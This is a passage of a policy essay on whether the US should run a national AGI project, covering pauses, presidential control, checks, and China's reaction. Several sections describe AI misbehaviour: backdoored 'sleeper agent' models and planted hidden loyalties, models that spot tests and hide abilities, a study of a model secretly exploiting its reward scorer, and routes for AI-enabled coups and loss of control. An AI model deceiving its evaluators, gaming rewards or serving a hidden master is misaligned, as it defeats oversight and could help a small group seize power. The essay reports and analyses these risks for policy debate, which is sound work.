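Supporters of a central project argue that it could stop when competing firms can't. There is some evidence that competition keeps firms from stopping. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less careful developer was getting ahead. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that Anthropic weakened the policy in February 2026 because of competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources toward speed. But firms can sometimes stop. Voss also reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run of one kind in August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra received the company's highest rating for danger from hacking.

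Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the main advantage of a central project is that it would have a single set of rules for when to pause. With no American competitor, nobody could gain by choosing weaker rules. Besides the expert board described earlier, she proposes tests for abilities that could cause large-scale damage, such as guiding an amateur through every step of making a biological weapon. Staff would report worrying abilities well before they reached the level that required a pause.

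She would also make the project stop at four points in the life of each model:

1. before the main training run begins
2. after that run, before further training that shapes how the model behaves
3. before the project's own staff use the model, for research or anything else
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

At each point, the technical staff would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The step could go ahead only if well over half of the board agreed. Nuclear regulators use a similar approach. A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States has to show that it expects a serious core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

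Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an emergency procedure modeled on Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production. A junior researcher who saw something alarming would call one designated person, who would halt the training run. This person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The researcher would have to justify the decision within about an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people, up to the board. The president could also order a halt. She acknowledges that someone could use these powers for sabotage, but a false alarm would usually delay training by an hour, which seems acceptable.

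These measures are sensible and stricter than anything the Commission suggested. Their weak point is the safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to write a convincing one for AI much more advanced than today's. Models can sometimes recognize a test and behave better or hide an ability, so a good result may be weak evidence of safety. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. She also expects that when tests are inconclusive, the project may be tempted to accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that an adversary will overtake it.

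In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that has gone beyond what safety research can handle stays dangerous during a pause, so the pause has to last until safety research catches up. Suppose again that safety research moves half as fast as a developer racing at full speed. If the project were one year's racing ahead of safety research, it would have to pause for two years, which a lead of six months or a year wouldn't cover. If it stopped when it was only three months' racing ahead, a six-month lead would be just enough. A lead would therefore give safety research time to catch up only if the project stopped soon after it got into danger, when the evidence of danger is likely to be weakest.

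Forethought doubts that politicians would let the project stop. If the government had created the project to beat China to AGI, slowing down at the crucial moment would be politically harder than if it had never declared a race. A merger also wouldn't end all domestic rivalry, since teams within the project could compete with each other.

Forethought adds that competition sometimes makes companies safer. They look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and try to win customers who want reliable AI. A merger would weaken these incentives. Instead of merging the labs, the government could set the same testing rules for all of them, so that no American company could gain by testing less. Most of the critics' other plans for slowing development also leave the labs separate.

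The Apollo program is probably the best historical evidence that a central project can stop to fix a safety problem. In January 1967, a fire on the launchpad killed three astronauts. NASA put off crewed flights for about 20 months, redesigned the spacecraft and still reached the Moon by President Kennedy's deadline. No company was waiting to take its place, and the public wanted to know what had gone wrong. But NASA stopped only after the deaths, although engineers had warned about fire hazards in the spacecraft before the accident. A project that lost control of an AGI might not get the chance to redesign it.

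Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high for both a national project and private competition with little regulation. They think the project could apply safeguards centrally and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, which they expect the private race to do badly. These are the judgments of two people who want a halt, and other researchers would rate both risks lower. Anyone who accepts the comparison should want a law, passed before the project starts, that gives it the right to stop and a budget that doesn't depend on staying ahead of China.

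## Who would control the AGI that the project built?

The president would probably control the AGI, because the project would sit in the executive branch and whoever ran it would answer to the White House. Presidents already have enormous power, but they have to use it through officials, soldiers and engineers, who sometimes refuse. AGI could do much of those people's work. Most of the proposed safeguards are sensible, but few would stop a president who already had a working AGI and wanted to ignore them.

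### What refusal does now

The atomic bomb made the American government far more powerful abroad but did little to increase its control at home, because it was no help in reading the mail, collecting taxes or finding out who was organizing a protest. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would have needed about as many willing helpers in 1946 as in 1936.

The people a leader relies on to seize power can refuse to help. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, a special forces commander later testified that he didn't carry out an order to drag lawmakers from the National Assembly. The lawmakers voted against the decree within hours. More often, an official resists by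 asking for the order in writing, calling a lawyer, working slowly or talking to a reporter.

The US executive branch has roughly two million civilian employees and 1.3 million active-duty troops. If a president today wanted to search the tax returns of everyone who had donated to the other party, it would take many agents, and some would object. An AI system trained to obey could do it overnight, and nobody outside a small office would need to know.

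Soldiers are harder for AI to replace than officials. An AI could plan an arrest, but without people to carry it out, it would need drones or robots, and the factories that make them take years to build. So office workers and engineers would probably be the first to lose the power to stop a president by refusing orders, while a president might still need the army for some time.

### Three routes to a seizure of power

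*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group take power. A president, a general or the head of an AI company could lead such a group.

The simplest way for one person to take control is to use AI that is openly loyal to them. A president could order the agencies and the armed forces to use systems that follow presidential instructions. It would sound reasonable to argue that the Constitution already puts the president in charge of both. Each replacement of an official or soldier with AI might look like a way to save money. By the time the president gave an illegal order, many of the people who would have refused it would already have been replaced.

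A hidden loyalty is harder to arrange but also harder to oppose. Someone with access to the training process could train a model to behave normally until it received a signal, or to quietly favor one person's interests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues showed that a simple version works by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building new ones, a hidden loyalty could spread to later generations and eventually into military equipment.

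The third route is exclusive access. The leaders of a project could keep its strongest model for themselves and use huge numbers of copies for hacking, weapons design, propaganda and planning the coup. A lead of a few months might be enough for a coup if AI research speeds up as sharply as in Gan's scenario.

A single secret project would make it much easier for its leaders to keep exclusive access to the most capable model. No other American lab would have a comparable model, and no customers would be asking for the latest version, so the leaders could use a new model for months before outsiders knew it existed.

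Leaders would also find it easier to plant a hidden loyalty in the models, because few independent experts could test them and every agency might use models from the same training process. But the project's tight security could make this harder for anyone else, such as a foreign spy or a resentful engineer.

Whether an AI is openly loyal to a particular person or group depends less on who builds it than on who orders it. Still, a private company can refuse a government request, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. The head of a government laboratory has less freedom to refuse because the president can fire them.

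All three routes are hypothetical. A plotter would take a large risk by trusting an AI with the takeover while sidelining the people most likely to notice if it misbehaved. That risk might deter someone careful, but if it didn't, an attempted coup could end with everyone, including the plotter, losing control of the AI.

### Forethought's case against a single project

In December 2024, Forethought published a rough research note, updated in March 2025, on whether the West should have one AGI project or several. It compares how each option would affect racing, security and concentration of power. Its best guess is that a single project would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power.

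Merging AI companies into one project would concentrate power in three ways. First, it would remove competitors, who have the skill to spot wrongdoing in a rival's models and a reason to expose it. Second, it would leave everyone else with weaker AI, because a monopoly doesn't have to sell good models cheaply and soon, as companies competing for customers do. Third, it would tie the project closely to the government, because a president could pay much closer attention to one project than to five.

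The effects on racing are much less clear. A bigger lead over China might leave more time for safety work later, but China might respond by merging its own labs, and might do so more efficiently than the US.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure, more money to secure them and closer help from the government. It would also be a more attractive target, and spies might start earlier, before its defenses were ready. Forethought suggests that a merger would do more to keep the model weights from terrorists and small states than from China, because China has the skill to get past strong defenses and would be trying harder.

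Good design could reduce the concentration of power. A project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Congress could forbid it to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. In a stricter version, the project would do only the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests, and then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would do the rest. But all of these limits would be matters of policy, and a monopoly may lose nothing by dropping a rule about sharing, because its customers have no rival to switch to.

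Forethought is open about how unsure it is, and tells readers who are very confident that a merger would be good that they shouldn't be. It lists several ways in which its own guess could be wrong:

- Only a single project might be able to protect its weights well enough.
- Regulation might fail to stop several Western labs from racing each other.
- Someone might design checks on a single project that would hold.
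- The dangers of misaligned AI, or of terrorists getting hold of AI, might be so great that concentrated power mattered less.

A lot depends on the last of these. The note puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many researchers would say. Someone who thought it was 50 percent might accept nearly all of the reasoning and still prefer one project, since every additional lab is another chance for somebody to build an AI that escapes control. (Such a person might well prefer no project at all.)

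Some people support an early merger because they expect one to happen anyway and want it done properly. Forethought agrees that it would be better to plan a good merger now if one is coming, but doubts that one is. Rising costs will reduce the number of labs, though not necessarily to one. If AGI cost each lab $200 billion to build and total sales were $500 billion, two labs could split the sales and both make a profit. To stop one lab from pulling far ahead, the government could make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

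The note concludes that a good version of either arrangement would be better than a bad version of the other, and that how well the projects are run matters more than how many there are. That seems right, but the comparison slightly favors having several projects, because one lab in a badly run group of five might still be willing to expose the others, a check that a badly run monopoly would lack.

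### The 2026 argument over state control

Public debate about who should own AI intensified in June 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public half of the stock in the largest AI companies. David Sacks, who chaired the president's council of science advisers, replied that he understood the idea's appeal but that government control would be worse. He warned of a "corporate-government fusion" and a social credit system like the one he attributes to the Chinese Communist Party, according to the ANI news agency's *David Sacks Warns Govt AI Control Risks 'CCP-Style' System* (2026). He expects a state that controls AI to use it for surveillance and censorship, deciding what people see and what they may post.

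In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), free-market policy analyst Adam Thierer argues more broadly against both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" nationalization, in which it takes equity stakes or a share of profits. (Cheng and Katzke instead use "soft nationalization" for government control without ownership.) He argues that markets show what works by letting many firms try different things, while under public ownership officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He would address AI's risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

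Sacks and Thierer were answering proposals much milder than a Manhattan Project. Their objections apply more strongly to a project, because someone who distrusted one half-public company could switch to another, while a project that merged the companies would leave no alternative. But they assume that private AI will stay competitive. If the first company to automate its own research pulled far ahead, its chief executive, whom voters could not remove, could gain exclusive access to AGI.

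Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, thinks leaving AI to a few owners is the greater danger. He wants the government to take the labs without paying their owners. In an October 2026 column for the news site Zeteo, he described AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He republished the column three days later as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), after readers took it for a call to rescue the companies.

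Ackerman argues that the labs' owners are untrustworthy and have inflated a bubble that threatens the economy, that their product will destroy office jobs, and that some of their own researchers think it could kill everyone. He cites Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of that within a decade above 10 percent. Ackerman sees this as a question of sovereignty, of whether the people or the oligarchs are in charge. None of these reasons is about reaching AGI first, and a government that seized the labs because of them might slow the labs down or close them, so supporters of a crash program can't easily count him as an ally.

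His case against the owners is stronger than his method of replacing them. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, but that law gives its powers to the president, who would then direct the labs. Taking the labs without payment would also conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation for private property the government takes. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without approval from Congress, the Supreme Court made him give them back.

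Other supporters of public ownership care much more about who profits from AI or what it is for than about the race. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for nationalization on the grounds that the public's work built AI. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that the purpose of AI is to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and that a new owner wouldn't change that. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders hope that public models could follow democratic values instead of corporate profits. Somebody would have to decide what those values were, and it might well be the administration in power.

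Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that it had long seemed to him it might be better if AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. But it is reasonable to distrust both chief executives and presidents, and evidence against one group doesn't make the other more trustworthy, so a public project would need safeguards that could constrain the people running it.

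### Shared access for Congress and the courts

Davidson and his colleagues want several parts of the government to have access to a project's AI, so that no single official has the only powerful system. A congressional committee could use a model to search the project's records for suspicious orders. A judge could use one to check a technical claim by the government's lawyers.

Congress did something like this for the atomic bomb in 1946, when it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. By law, the new Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee was influential for three decades, although it came to promote nuclear power as much as supervise it.

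An administration could cut off access to information about the project in several ways. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force. A judge dismissed the case, and the office didn't appeal. Courts can order an administration to share information, but the marshals who enforce court orders work for the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. Congress's best tool is its control over funding, which works only while the project needs more money.

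Congress would be safer with its own computers and its own copy of the model. The Government Accountability Office might be a good place for them, because its head serves a 15-year term and only Congress can remove him or her. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so the office could inspect and warn but couldn't order the project to stop.

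A second copy would also give thieves a second target, and if the model had a hidden loyalty, Congress's copy would have it too. A model from a different developer would be a better check, but a full merger would leave no other developer to build one.

### Published rules for model behavior

A project could publish the rules it trains its models to follow, as labs already do. For example, Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 under which its model Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. A similar rule might forbid military AI from helping to arrest legislators or block an election, whoever gives the order.

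A rule that the AGI must follow the law is much weaker than it looks, because the executive branch has its own lawyers to interpret the law. In 2002 the Justice Department advised the CIA that waterboarding was legal, and later withdrew the advice. An AGI that accepted the department's opinion would have gone along with the waterboarding. The rules would need to specify whose interpretation counts, and a final court ruling is a better choice than a memo from the president's lawyers.

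Even well-written rules bind only the models trained on them. Anthropic's constitution covers its main public models, and the company acknowledged that some of its specialized models didn't fully fit it. A secret project could show inspectors one model and give its leaders another.

Publishing the rules would still help the staff, who could point to a written standard when they refused to build something. An outside body would have to test every model in use and control whether each one could run to enforce the rules against the president. The military could help by refusing any system the body hadn't approved, but the president, as commander in chief, could overrule it.

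### Audits for hidden loyalties

An audit for hidden loyalties would check the training data, the record of who changed the model, and how the model behaves in thousands of staged situations. In one, a cabinet secretary might ask for help with something that would hurt whoever the model is suspected of secretly serving.

Researchers at Anthropic tried a version of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to secretly pursue the goal of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

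This is encouraging for the method, though finding a loyalty in a much more capable model could be far harder. It also suggests that auditors need access to the model's weights and training data. A project that protects its weights properly will give very few people access to them, and its leaders would choose those people. If the leaders had planted the loyalty themselves, they would have good reason to give the auditors edited training data.

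Congress could require the project to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and to store a copy outside the executive branch. The record-keeping would have to start before the first large training run, because missing records are hard to reconstruct. Auditors would also need analysis tools built outside the project, in case the project's own tools had the same hidden loyalty as the AGI.

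Even a perfect audit for hidden loyalties would miss the simplest route to a coup, which is for the project to openly train its models to obey the president.

### A say for the allies

A big advantage of allied governments as a check is that an American president can't fire them. Allies with votes on the project's board could refuse to approve a dangerous use of the AGI, and their staff inside the project could report what they saw. Forethought's January 2026 note on an international project includes a draft treaty in plain English.

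The wartime precedent is discouraging. In July 1945 Britain consented to the use of the bomb, as the Quebec Agreement required. A year later Congress passed a law that cut off most nuclear cooperation, and many of its members didn't know the agreement existed. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent, which it couldn't keep because the bombs and the factories were in America. Britain had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

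Today's allies have more to bargain with. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and chip factories need its engineers and spare parts to keep those machines running. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan could together withhold new supplies if Washington broke its promises. That would hurt a project that was still growing, but a project that already had its chips could run on them for years.

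Allies might also hold part of the key that decrypts the model weights, so that nobody could start the system without their consent. This safeguard is weak because a model's weights normally have to be decrypted while it runs, and the computers would be on guarded American soil. Putting some of the data centers in allied countries would let those governments physically switch them off, but it would also give foreign spies more sites to break into.

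## How would China respond?

China would probably respond to a declared American AGI project by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal American results. It might also sabotage the project, though a physical attack on American soil is much less likely. On the public evidence, China is not running a crash program for AGI today, so an American program could start the race that its supporters say is already under way.

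### Is China racing already?

Chinese leaders have mentioned AGI, but most of their policy is about using AI. In April 2023 the Politburo, a body of about two dozen top Communist Party leaders, said the country should attach importance to "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese phrase can mean AGI or just AI with many uses. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. This fits what Chan told Congress about Chinese policymakers' goals.

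The state also spends heavily, mostly on chips and on industry in general. In May 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in January 2025 it set up an AI fund with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). The state will take years to spend the chip fund, while companies now invest that much in AI in about two and a half weeks. Provinces and state banks also contribute money beyond these funds, and nobody outside the government has a reliable figure for the total.

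Chinese labs are more openly ambitious than the government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's aim was AGI. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. One exception is Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who described superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. American labs talked this way for years without a government project behind them, so these statements are weak evidence about the Chinese state.

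China also lacks some of the usual signs of a secret weapons program. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models, which anyone can download, partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. A government in a race might tolerate open models because they win customers and hurt American competitors, but releasing them would be an odd way to guard a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise finds none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation.

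The Chinese Communist Party has begun to use strong language about losing control of AI. On November 16, 2026, its theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers also understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

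Beijing's AI safety framework also warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* The Straits Times reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to develop it slowly. But it could also decide that it can't leave such a dangerous technology to careless foreigners, which is how many Americans reason about China.

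The historian Niall Ferguson argues that there is a race. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes a barely controlled AI race between two superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. He is right if "race" means hard competition over AI in general. But the case for a Manhattan Project depends on the narrower claim that China is trying to reach AGI first, and the public evidence for that is weak.

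### How much could China build?

A Chinese crash program would start with far fewer chips than an American one. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They counted rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside. They estimate that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed closely, only two were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

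Horinger is growing slowly by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

The 7 percent figure compares two sites, but a crash program could pool chips from many. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each with about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100. If Beijing had seized them all, it would have had roughly 60 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. It could have added older Huawei chips and Nvidia chips already in China, but it would still have been poorly placed to surpass the United States in computing power. Horinger holds only about a ninth of those 910Cs, so the chips are also widely scattered, which one wouldn't expect of a country rushing toward a single goal.

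Chinese factories won't close the gap soon. Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia will also get more computing power out of each gigabyte, and that advantage will grow from nearly three times to nine.

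American policy could change China's supply of AI computing power faster than Chinese industry can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, nearly as much as Colossus 2, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A secret national project could hardly depend on rented chips, though, because the United States could cut off access. In late November, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Washington and the American labs had just moved against rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation at the same time.

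Having fewer chips makes it harder for China to win a race by building AGI itself. It also makes spying and sabotage more attractive, because both cost far less than a data center.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma is a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. Neither side has to want a conflict. With AGI, it might go like this:

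1. American officials fear that China will reach AGI first, so they announce a project and describe it as defensive.
2. Chinese officials can't see American intentions. They can see that the United States is pooling its chips, and they can read supporters of the project who promise dominance over every rival. They merge China's leading labs.
3. American intelligence reports the merger. Officials in Washington take it as proof that they were right about China, and Congress doubles the budget.

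In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and countries cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AGI would be hard to classify as either, because a model that can find every flaw in a country's own power grid can also find the flaws in another country's. It is unclear whether AGI would make attacking easier than defending, but a project whose stated purpose is a decisive advantage gives other countries reason to assume the worst.

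AI capabilities are also harder to assess than missile silos, which each superpower could photograph during the Cold War. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that such assessments are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could each believe they were ahead. Both might then enter a crisis expecting to win, even if one's hackers were already inside the other's systems undetected.

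### Precedents from the nuclear age

In 1942, as the American atomic bomb project grew into a huge industrial effort, German officials decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and kept their own work small. The scientists who feared a German bomb had good reasons. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive, and the uranium mines of occupied Czechoslovakia.

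American investigators did not find solid proof that Germany had no atomic bomb until November 1944, in papers German scientists had left in Strasbourg. The discovery changed almost nothing at Los Alamos. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning there was no German bomb to deter, and he is usually described as the only scientist who did so. Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded the Soviet Union, then an ally, as the real enemy. A national AGI project could easily outlast its first justification in the same way. By the time anyone proved that China had no such program, thousands of people would have jobs and reputations that depended on continuing.

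Being wrong about Germany didn't make Germany more dangerous, but being wrong about the "missile gap", to which Lovely compared the Commission's claims, had worse results. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had brought the estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25.

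The United States kept building anyway, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American lead, and the Soviet Union then built long-range missiles as fast as it could. When an agreement froze both forces in 1972, the Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based launchers built or under construction, compared with 1,054 American ones. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who oversaw the American build-up, admitted in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning.

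The Soviet bomb program is the clearest case of a rival reacting to a crash program. In 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing papers on fission. He guessed that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin. His letter and reports from spies helped start a Soviet program in 1943, which stayed small until Hiroshima. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, the former head of his secret police, in charge of a special committee with almost unlimited resources, including prison labor. Groves had guessed that the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one four years after Hiroshima. President Truman responded by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb.

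The Soviet bomb program also offers some support for an AGI project. Stalin started it while the United States was his ally, before anyone had threatened him with a bomb, so American restraint might not have prevented it. But the American success plainly led him to speed it up. Flyorov had suspected an American bomb program because American physicists stopped publishing on fission. If the best American AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to a guarded site, China would notice sooner than Stalin did.

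### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the best-developed argument that a race would be self-defeating. They accept what supporters of a race believe and ask what would follow, without trying to show that superintelligence is near or dangerous. They focus on superintelligence rather than AGI because AGI might help a country only gradually, as it spread through the economy.

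1. A race makes sense only if the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. That would take a sudden leap in ability, because rivals could match a gradual one. It would also take a way to defeat nuclear deterrence.
2. A race also makes sense only if governments are rational, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence could do. A rival that didn't understand it wouldn't be racing.
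3. A nuclear-armed rival that does understand it will see an American project as a threat to its existence, and may attack before the project finishes.
4. If nobody attacks, the builders may lose control of the system. A leap sudden enough to leave every rival behind also leaves very little time to develop controls, and an AI that could defeat any army would be the worst one to lose control of.
5. If the builders keep control, a handful of people gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country gains over China. A project meant to protect liberal democracy could end it.

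Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no reason to race. The United States might hide how close it was, which seems unlikely for something that needs enormous data centers. Or China might expect to win, but that requires a race so close that neither country has a lead it could use to work on safety. Without good security, China can steal the project's results and keep up, but good security gives it more reason to attack.

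In one war game about AI races, the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is only weak evidence about what a president would do, because the players risked nothing real.

The paper then turns to game theory. The numbers below show how much each outcome is worth, with the American score first. (The paper itself seems to print the scores for the two mixed outcomes in reverse order.)

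| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States does slightly better by racing if China races, but much better by holding back if China holds back. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each side will hold back if it trusts the other enough to do the same. The better choice for the United States therefore depends on how likely China is to hold back.

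- Holding back is worth 10*p*.
- Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1 + *p*.

Holding back is better for the United States when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, where *p* is the chance that China holds back. This is true whenever *p* is above one in nine, so the United States should hold back even if it is 85 percent sure that China will race.

This result depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent sure that China would hold back before holding back itself. If it were more than 10, racing would always be better, as it was in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they expect racing alone to lead to war, loss of control or tyranny. A supporter who thinks the United States could avoid all three will set it much higher.

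A supporter of the project could reject the paper's premise of a decisive advantage, as Arbel and Tokson do, but this would remove the main reason to race as well as the danger of war. The remaining option is to reject the premise that China would understand the threat in time and be willing to act on it, as Aschenbrenner seems to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that his plan appears to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war.

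The United States might have a reason to race even if China hasn't grasped the importance of superintelligence, though Katzke and Futerman say it wouldn't. Washington might want to finish before China catches on, and a supporter could cite China's apparent lack of interest in AGI as a reason to hurry. But that supporter can no longer say that China is already racing, and a public Manhattan Project would very likely alert China to the importance of superintelligence.

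### How likely is a war?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026 by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, reaches a similar conclusion with less confidence about war. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent. The triple risk is that of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI. Supporters of a project often leave out the first, but an American project might provoke China into a serious effort and then lose to it.

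Rendall and his co-authors give several reasons to doubt that a country would attack to stop a rival's AI. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so officials may dismiss the danger as science fiction. An attack might not work. The target would also be a nuclear power doing something that looked harmless. From above, a data center in Texas looks much the same whether it is training a superintelligence or running a chatbot.

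They don't rule out a Chinese attack. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent an unfavorable change in the balance of power. An attack would be more likely if American AI had obviously begun to improve itself very quickly. A race would also raise tension over Taiwan and its chip factories, since Beijing claims the island. They also worry that weaker nuclear powers might let AI make more of their launch decisions as they fell behind.

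Leaders often ignore a threat until it has hurt someone. This seems a better guide to how governments behave than Katzke and Futerman's assumption that everyone is rational and well informed. The habit makes war less likely, but that isn't much comfort because, as Rendall and his co-authors note, it also makes officials underestimate the danger of losing control of AGI.

### MAIM, or deterrence by sabotage

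China would have options short of war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that these options would be enough to stop any country from seizing AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Schmidt also chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, which recommended AGI "moonshots" the same year.

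"Superintelligence Strategy" names its idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence. China will be at its mercy if the United States keeps control of the system, and in danger along with everyone else if it doesn't. Chinese leaders therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project, and American leaders would have the same reason if China were ahead. Since each side can expect the other to sabotage its project, neither should try to build superintelligence first.

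A Manhattan Project would be an especially good target. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a compound in the desert that satellites could easily watch. Many of its best researchers would be Chinese nationals, whom Chinese intelligence could recruit or threaten. Burying the data center would protect it from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction.

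They describe a ladder of actions that a rival could take, from the quietest to the most violent:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read the staff's messages, break into their phones and learn what the project is doing.
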